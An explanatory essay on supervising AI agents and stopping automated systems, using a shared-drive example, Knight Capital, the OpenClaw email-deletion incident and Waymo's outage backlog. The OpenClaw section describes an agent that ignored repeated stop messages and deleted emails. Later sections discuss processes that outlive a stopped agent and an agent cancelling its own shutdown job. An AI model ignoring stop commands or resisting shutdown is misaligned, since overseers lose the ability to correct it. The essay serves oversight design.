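The length of a turn also affects whether a person can realistically watch it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to follow on a screen. But the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Watching a turn that long is closer to Mackworth's task, and many users surely leave to do something else.

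Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is accurate, a person who notices a mistake late can usually still repair it. But 0.8% is still nearly 8,000 actions, and the average is a poor guide to an agent whose job is to delete files.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the rise in automatic approval. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent weakens the skill, attention and judgement that supervision requires. On this account, automatic approval is rising partly because people are becoming less able to supervise the work.

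They also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to judge and improve their systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it is fluently and confidently written. If developers count that approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that prompt scrutiny, even if nobody intends it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person must follow as they happen. They add that agents may be improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and a tired person may not read them.

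Their evidence for decline comes largely from other kinds of automation, users' self-reports and research on chatbots. It makes the danger credible, but neither it nor Anthropic's figures measure whether people get worse at supervising agents over months of use. Both accounts could be right, because experienced users could interrupt more often over everyday irritations while becoming less likely to spot a rare, dangerous action.

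Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds, which could work on the shared drive as follows.

| Kind of remedy | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask the manager what evidence shows that a folder is unused before the agent starts on it |
| Decision design | Group related deletions for review, and have software check first that backups exist |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track whether reviews get shorter as the work gets more complex, and plant known errors |
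| Training and exercises | Teach the manager to recognise failing attention, and have them sort some folders by hand |
| Workload and scheduling | Require breaks, and have two people take turns watching a long run |
| Role design | Choose an overseer who knows the files and does not benefit from clearing them quickly |

They recommend combining several of these remedies. An advantage of breaks, rotations and planted errors is that they do not depend on tired people realising how tired they are. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has risks. An employer could use the data to judge staff performance, and people might learn to satisfy the measure without watching more carefully. None of the remedies would let a person keep up with 50 deletions a second, so the company would still need the recoverable bin.

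Planted errors could also help settle the disagreement with Anthropic, which planted dangerous commands in approval prompts in an experiment with 1,053 testers. A similar test could plant them in work that people are only watching, and compare new users with experienced ones. The company with the shared drive could add a decoy folder called "Signed contracts" to a supervised run and measure how long the manager takes to stop the agent, instead of assuming 82 seconds.

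## What happens when someone presses stop

Pressing stop helps only if the signal reaches the machine, the machine halts, and it ends up in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. "Stop" can also mean at least six different operations. For the agent clearing the shared drive, they would work like this:

| Operation | What happens on the shared drive | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
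| Cut power | The agent's program ends at once | Perhaps a folder that the agent has only half moved |
| Halt in a controlled way | The agent finishes the current file, then ends | The files it has already deleted are still gone |
| Pause and hold | The agent keeps running but deletes nothing until someone tells it to continue | An agent with full access, ready to carry on |
| Refuse new work | The agent finishes this run and accepts no others | The rest of the run |
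| Revoke access | The drive rejects the agent's commands | A running agent that may still have access to other systems |
| Undo | Someone restores the deleted files | An agent that may delete them again |

To get the signed contract back and keep it, the manager needs both a halt and an undo.

### Safe states for presses, aircraft and cars

Factory engineers classify stops using the standard IEC 60204-1, part of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021). Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises its three categories:

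- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting a machine down in an emergency, but category 2 is not, because it leaves the power on and the machine could start moving again.

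Cutting the power may not stop a machine at once. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the motors can act as brakes before the power is cut. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an industrial robot controller, describes a robot that brakes this way and loses power after about a second. The right category depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

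A metal press can usually lose power safely, because it does nothing once its parts stop moving. An aircraft in flight is not in a safe state until it lands, perhaps half an hour later, and until then pilots who switch off the autopilot have to fly the aircraft themselves. The 2006 edition of the international standard for emergency stops exempted machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2006).

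A car can stop within seconds, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. SAE's driving standard, J3016, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault, the car might reach it by pulling onto the hard shoulder or by braking in its lane.

The safe state of an AI agent also depends on its task. Suppose the agent is moving the contract to an archive. If it copies the file, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, the company can stop it at any moment without losing the contract. If it deletes the original before saving the copy, stopping it between those steps could lose the only version.

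### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose software, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how SMARS malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight had installed new code on SMARS's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg's orders were complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

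When the market opened, orders with this signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. Because it had no working counter, it kept sending smaller orders long after it had filled the customers' original ones. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but could not explain them. The positions were in an account that collected trades from several sources. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display the account's limits or sound an alarm. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

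Knight also had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system. They searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Disconnecting SMARS would have been disruptive, because it normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A rule to disconnect it whenever positions passed a set size and nobody could explain them would have settled in advance whether to accept that disruption.

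When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies. In others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted Knight.

### Automatic limits on trading

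The SEC's market access rule, which Knight violated, requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, has an abnormal price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but the limit did not block any orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders within a second or so. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal trading, but even a $200 million limit would have taken effect in less than a minute and a half, without anyone having to diagnose the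 fault.

The shared drive could have a similar limit. If the agent normally deletes a few hundred files an hour, the drive could block further deletions after a thousand until the manager responds. This would cap the damage even if the manager were asleep.

### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, without confirmation. Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini and instructed it through chat messages. She wanted to stop it but could not do so from her phone.

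Yue's instruction to the agent to wait for approval had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software summarises older parts of a conversation to make room for new ones. The agent lost her instruction during compaction.

Willison reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to clear out old messages. She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying the agent did not stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

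Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that it deleted over 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's messages probably failed because they reached the agent as ordinary conversation and did not trigger the separate mechanism that cancels a run. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, shows that the program had previously recognised only the command `/stop` and six single words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The word had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not count, although "stop" alone probably would have.

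The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. OpenClaw then added "do not do that" (OpenClaw release notes, 2026), so all three of Yue's messages would now work. But the program still requires an exact match, and "stop deleting my emails" is not on the list. Looser matching would catch more emergencies, but might also halt the agent when someone asks it to add a stop to a travel plan.

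A separate stop button avoids this problem. Replit's coding agent also accepts messages while it works, but its Stop control is separate from the message queue. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but much of the fault was in the design, since few people in a hurry would guess which ways of saying "stop" a program accepts.

### What can outlive a halted agent

Even when the stop command works, it may end only the agent's main process. Several other things can continue or remain:

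- **Commands already sent.** OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that an ordinary message does not interrupt a command that is already running, and that some commands continue in the background after the agent stops waiting for them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to end background processes by asking the agent to do it. That is an awkward remedy when the agent has just ignored its instructions.
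- **Sub-agents.** An agent can start others to work on parts of a task. OpenClaw's `/stop` command also ends the sub-agents started by that run and reports how many it stopped. But All Things How's *How to Stop the OpenClaw Gateway Safely* warns that shutting down OpenClaw's central program incorrectly can leave sub-agents behind. They can also be hard to see. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's list of running sessions does not give sub-agents their own rows.
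- **Scheduled and interrupted jobs.** In February 2026 Willison described how Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, skips a scheduled task while its app is closed and runs it when the app reopens. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) lets some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but dangerous if someone ended the task on purpose.
- **Credentials.** The agent's password or access token may still work after its process has ended, so a sub-agent or restarted copy could use it.
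- **Half-finished changes.** The agent may have moved half a folder, or deleted a file without updating the index that points to it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. This matters when someone presses stop, because removing the permission can block a deletion even if part of the agent is still trying to carry it out.

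### A stop procedure for the shared drive

The company could write the following procedure before the agent's first run:

1. Cancel the run with a dedicated stop control. The main agent can then issue no new commands.
2. Remove the agent's permission to change the drive. This blocks sub-agents, background commands and restarted copies that use the same account.
3. End the sub-agents and background commands. They may have access to other systems, such as email.
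4. Cancel scheduled and queued jobs, and turn off automatic resumption. Otherwise the deletions could start again overnight.
5. Watch the number of files on the drive for a few minutes. A steady number is better evidence than the agent's own report that it has stopped.
6. Save the logs and prevent the recycle bin from emptying. The company can then investigate and recover the files.
7. Restore the lost files, and complete or reverse any half-finished moves.
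8. Give the agent access again only after someone has found and fixed the cause.

The first two steps limit the damage and should take seconds, ideally with one button. Finding the cause comes last, but Knight's staff looked for it while the orders were still going out. If the company can automate only one step, it should probably automate the second, because the drive can enforce it without the agent's cooperation.

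This order suits deletions, but other tasks may need a different one. If an agent is halfway through updating payroll records, removing its access immediately could leave some employees with the old pay rate and others with the new one. Letting the agent finish the update before stopping it might be safer, as long as the update is correct.

### Interventions short of a full stop

Many problems do not require all eight steps. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes *interventions*, which change an automated process temporarily without shutting it down. The paper arranges them in six levels by the mental effort they require, especially planning.

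| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process for a while | Stop automatic parking until some children have passed | Pause deletions during a backup |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Drive past a construction site by hand | Sort the contracts folder by hand |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current task | Reduce the car's speed through a scenic landscape | Spare files less than ten years old in this run |
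| 4 | Changes a setting to explore its effect | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether it prevents a false alarm | Try the ten-year limit on one folder and inspect the list |
| 5 | Changes settings for a future period or type of case | Water the garden less for several days | Spare all finance files until the audit ends |
| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delay several household appliances until the sun is out | Reschedule deletions, backups and archiving together |

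A level 1 pause takes the least thought but may be the most useful response when something looks wrong, so the levels do not measure urgency. Herrmann derived them from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them on users.

Herrmann's main argument for interventions is that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when restarting is slow and expensive. Some also turn a system off and forget to turn it back on. Truck drivers, for example, sometimes disable automatic braking near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in can trigger it unnecessarily. A button that suspended the braking briefly and then restored it would prevent them from driving on without it.

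When a pause causes little disruption, the manager who sees ten odd deletions could also act on weaker evidence, because losing two minutes to checking is much better than losing an afternoon's work.

But Herrmann's interventions end automatically, which is risky if the machine is faulty. A two-minute pause would not have fixed Knight's eighth server. The same concern applies to a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. On the shared drive, a timer could end a pause made for a backup, but a pause prompted by a suspicious deletion should last until a person has checked the deletion.

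Herrmann also suggests that frequent interventions point to a need for a permanent change. If the manager pauses the agent every week when it reaches the contracts folder, the company should exclude that folder.

### Who may press stop, and when to test it

In guidance on machine drives, Kollmorgen advises that stop functions must take priority over start functions, and that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. The company could apply this by letting any employee pause the agent but allowing only the manager and a deputy to restart it. The colleague who walks past and sees the contracts disappearing would then have the authority to pause the agent. An unnecessary pause would usually do little harm, while an unjustified restart could let the agent delete more files.

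A stop command sent by chat needs some restriction, because outsiders may also be able to send it. In March 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) reported that unauthorised senders could trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases, and rated the flaw medium severity. An attacker could use such a flaw to interrupt important work, such as an agent's response to a break-in. The company should therefore confirm that the sender is an employee, with a check quick enough for an emergency.

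The annual review that the SEC requires is a useful minimum for trading controls, but a review can miss the most important fault. Knight's initial assessment listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A better test would deliberately make the system malfunction and check whether the controls stopped it.

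The test should also resemble real use. Yue's test went well because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Compaction later interfered with the stop command too. According to Openclaw Newsletter (2026), `/stop` had no effect while OpenClaw was running a long compaction command, until its developers fixed the fault in June. A company that tested the stop only while the agent was idle or deleting files would have missed this.

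The company could test the stop command on a full-sized copy of the shared drive, pressing stop in separate trials while the agent is deleting files, compacting its conversation, running sub-agents or waiting for a scheduled job. In each trial, the company should count the files deleted after the press, then restart the computer and check that nothing resumes. Since software updates can change what a stop command does, it would be sensible to test before the first unattended run, after every update or change in permissions, and at least once a year.

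## When the machine asks a person for help

A stop button is useful only if a person notices that something is wrong. A machine can instead work alone until it judges that it has reached its limit, then call a person. The manager of the shared drive can do other work until the agent asks whether a contract is still in force.

When an action requires approval, a rule determines which actions the agent must ask about. With requests for help, the agent decides when to ask, so the manager's protection depends on how well the agent recognises its own limits.

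### From reaching a limit to handing over

A request for help has five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | A car driving itself on a motorway | An agent on the shared drive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | The car finds that the lane markings end ahead | The agent finds two versions of a signed contract | The machine is wrong but confident, so it never asks |
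| Ask | It sounds an alarm | It messages the manager | Nobody notices |
| Hold safely | It stays in its lane while it still can | It leaves both versions alone and works on other folders | Waiting causes harm |
| Inform the person | It shows where the markings end | It shows both versions and how they differ | The person answers without understanding |
| Hand over | The driver steers | The manager chooses a version | Each side assumes that the other is in charge |

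The machine also has to ask early enough for the answer to be useful. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, imagine a future air traffic system in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but that would take it too near a neighbouring controller's airspace. The software estimates that the neighbour would probably agree, but it has no authority to ask, so it consults its own controller. It also calculates the last point at which the turn would work, and the controller has to answer before then. If no answer came, the software could turn the aircraft left instead, which would make the flight longer but keep it clear of the neighbour's airspace.

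Nylin and colleagues want the software to time its question to suit what the controller is doing but always present the same level of detail, so that the controller knows what to expect. No such software exists, so they scripted the scenario in a simulator. The simulation illustrates the design but does not test whether controllers would work better with it.

### Takeover requests in cars

At level 3 of the SAE driving scale, the driver may stop watching the road until the car issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches something it can't handle, such as a crashed vehicle blocking the lane. Within that time, the driver has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose a response, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act.

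Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. But the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show some of the reasons:

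| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device, rather than not | 1.33 seconds longer |
| A large time budget, rather than a small one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time, rather than the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request by sound or vibration, rather than by sight alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so, probably because they had no need to hurry and could check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not necessarily aim for a fast takeover. Giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect problems further ahead, may do more for safety.

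A fast takeover can be a bad one. The studies measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, whether or not that was the right thing to do. Some studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A driver who looks up from a phone and grabs the steering wheel may lack *situation awareness*, which *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes as perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the paper's example, a driver sees that a sports car has a turned wheel, realises that it might pull out, and gets ready to brake.

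The driver also needs *mode awareness*, which means knowing what the automation is doing. A driver who takes the wheel but believes the car is still controlling its speed may not brake in time. De Winter and colleagues note that automation can improve situation awareness when drivers are motivated to stay attentive, because it frees them from the work of driving. This improvement is less likely at level 3, where the driver may be watching a film.

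Average takeover times are also a poor guide to crashes, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the takeover times excluded participants who did not respond. They do not recommend a safe time budget, but cite an earlier review that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. At 120 km/h, a car would have to detect a situation it can't handle about 330 metres ahead to give the driver ten seconds.

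Even ten seconds will not help a driver who has fallen asleep. The car could then stop safely by itself, but the SAE scale gives the car that fallback role only at level 4.

### When an AI agent stops to ask

An agent deleting files can usually wait much longer for an answer than a car can. The harder problem is deciding when to ask. Anthropic studied this in 500,000 Claude Code sessions for its February 2026 report on agent autonomy. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

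A separate sample of 500,000 completed turns showed the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | A similar case on the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Delete the old files or archive them? |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Does the accounts program still open? |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Does "old" mean two years or six? |
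| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | Can someone unlock the personnel folder? |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | May I empty the recycle bin? |

Most of these stops are about how to do the job rather than whether an action is dangerous. Some also require no self-knowledge. For example, an agent that lacks a required password cannot continue anyway.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect when it asks. Claude also classified how complex each task was and why the agent stopped.

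The rise could also occur because complex tasks involve more decisions. An agent that asked about one decision in twenty, chosen at random, would ask more often on complex tasks too. A better test would count how often the agent asked when it was about to make a mistake, and how often it made one without asking. The agent that misreads the dates on the shared drive would do badly on that test, because it doesn't detect its error and so doesn't ask.

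Anthropic recommends training models to recognise their uncertainty and raise it with people, as a supplement to permission systems and human oversight.

### Asking too much or too little

An agent that asks about every file leaves the manager with as much work as before, while one that never asks may delete the contract. A question is worth asking if:

*chance of a mistake × chance that asking prevents it × cost of the mistake > cost of asking*

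Suppose a question takes one minute of the manager's time, and the answer prevents half of the agent's mistakes. If a wrong deletion takes 200 minutes to repair, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%. If the deleted file is a contract that would take 20,000 minutes of legal work to replace, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 0.01%. It should never ask about a temporary file that takes a minute to recreate.

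The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. If it estimates the chance of deleting the wrong contract as one in a million when it is really one in a hundred, it will not ask for help. The company can guard against this by requiring approval for the contracts folder however confident the agent is.

Frequent questions can also cause approval fatigue, which makes each answer less valuable. If the manager's answers then prevented only one mistake in ten, asking about an ordinary file would be justified only when the agent's chance of error was at least 5%, rather than 1%.

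### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so their operators employ people elsewhere to help. In *remote assistance*, a person answers the car's question or suggests a path, and the car continues to drive itself. The person advises and the machine acts, which is the reverse of ordinary assistance.

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, can ask remote staff for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not continuously watch the cars, and a car can reject their advice. In its reply to a US Senate inquiry, published with that of the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), Waymo says that its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers.

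Some companies let remote staff do more. Tesla told the same inquiry that its staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles (16 km) an hour as a last resort, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Remote driving makes delays in the video link more serious, because a person steering from outdated pictures could hit something.

A car can also follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A request for help can therefore introduce a human error as well as correct a machine's.

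### How many machines one person can serve

Suppose each of a company's AI agents works for ten minutes, then needs two minutes of a person's attention. Each agent goes through a 12-minute cycle and needs the person for two of those minutes, so one person can serve 12 ÷ 2 = 6 agents. In general:

*number of machines = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time*

*= unattended time ÷ attention time + 1*

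The "plus one" is the machine that the person is helping while the others work.

Either doubling the unattended time to 20 minutes or halving the attention time to one minute raises the number of agents one person can handle from six to 11. Attention time includes the time needed to understand the problem, so if the person spends an extra minute working out what each agent was doing, the number falls from six to four.

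In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. If a request took 20 seconds to handle, by the formula each car could ask for help about once every 14 minutes. This is only an illustration, because some cars are parked and some staff deal with crashes and emergency services. The real rate is not public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often people help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say.

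### When many machines ask at once

The formula gives a maximum, which a person can reach only if the requests arrive one after another. If all six agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes while the person helps the other five.

Even when requests arrive at random, waits are long if the people answering them have little time to spare. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one person handles each in an average of two minutes. The average wait is two minutes if that person is busy half the time and 18 minutes if they are busy 90% of the time.

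The problem is much worse when one event makes many machines request help at once. Suppose a fleet has 20 operators who can each clear two requests a minute. They can easily handle a normal load of 20 requests a minute. If a citywide event raises the load to 100, the operators clear 40 and the queue grows by 60 every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
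|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 15 minutes |

If the load returned to normal after ten minutes, the operators would need another 30 minutes to clear the queue. Keeping up with the surge would take 50 operators, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

If each car sends one request and waits for the answer, the queue cannot grow larger than the fleet, but at that size every car is waiting.

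### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

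- **About noon.** Traffic lights began to fail, but Waymo's cars had no notable problems with them for several hours.
- **About 3 pm.** Waymo started returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power.
- **About 5 pm.** Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
- **About 5:55 pm.** Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

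Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, though Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In over 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had far fewer cars in the area.

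Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move, and declines to speculate about what else those workers experienced.

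People trying to report stuck cars also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

When Waymo's cars are unsure about a junction, they wait until remote staff answer, according to the company's filing. This wait makes the remote worker a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, although Waymo calls remote assistance "advice", which suggests that a car can manage without it.

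One car can reasonably stand still for a few seconds while it waits, but when many cars do so for minutes, they block traffic, and the congestion can bring other cars to a halt. Waymo's design made a single uncertain car cautious but did not make the street safe when hundreds of cars faced the same uncertainty.

### Preventing another backlog

Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of requests its cars make at dark junctions. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. Removing some of them gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, so the change is an improvement only if the cars are reliable at these junctions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo does not report how many of them had a person's help.

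It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert could save time, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

Other companies describe protections that do not depend on recognising a blackout. If nobody answers a request for help from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, another robotaxi company that replied to the Senate inquiry, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if they are too busy. Neither company offers evidence from an event as large as the San Francisco outage, and pulling over may be impossible on a street that is already full.

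Outsiders can't easily judge how well Waymo would now cope with a similar outage. At a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

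A remedy for power cuts may not help with the next citywide problem. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

An office could face a smaller version of the same problem if 40 AI agents lost access to the shared drive at once and each requested the same password. Software that grouped the requests into one question would let the manager answer them all together. Until the answer arrives, each agent should leave its files in a state that is safe for hours, in case the manager is away.

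## Whether the machine will accept being stopped

The stop procedure for the shared drive, like all supervised autonomy, depends on the assumption that the agent will not work against it. For most machines this assumption is safe. Knight Capital's trading software did enormous damage, but it had no way to lock out the staff who were trying to deal with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about its off switch and no means of protecting itself, so whether it shuts down depends only on people.

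An AI agent may have both the information and the means to avoid being stopped. The agent on the shared drive might read the company's stop procedure, and it might be able to edit the scheduled job that ends its run at 5 pm.

### Why a goal can count against stopping

Suppose the manager tells the agent to free 500 gigabytes, and by 5 pm it will have freed only 300. If the agent picks whichever actions are most likely to free 500, they will include cancelling the 5 pm job that would stop it. This can happen without anyone programming a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which cannot bring any once someone has switched it off. Thornley explains that in this literature, a machine "wants" something if it acts as if it does.

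In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) says this argument needs more support than it usually gets, at least as a reason to expect catastrophe. If one of an agent's goals is to respect what people ask for, cancelling the 5 pm job helps with that goal and harms another, and the argument does not establish which matters more. A request to stop also changes the situation. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

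Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that machines are likely to resist being stopped. Thorstad says that Krakovna and Kramar assume an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. In a new situation, most of those goals favour something other than shutting down. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new situations better than this. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related proof by Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would lead to.

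These are good objections to the claim that capable agents will nearly always resist. But they depend on the agent having learned to give enough weight to people's requests, and designers still have to make that happen.

### The off-switch game

One proposal is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Its only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

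Suppose the agent on the shared drive is considering whether to delete a folder. The folder has a 0.8 probability of being clutter, in which case deleting it is worth +10 to the company, and a 0.2 probability of containing something important, in which case deleting it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
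| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Defer to someone who tosses a coin | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 | 2 |
| Defer to someone who allows every good deletion and 86.4% of bad ones | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20 | About 4.5 |

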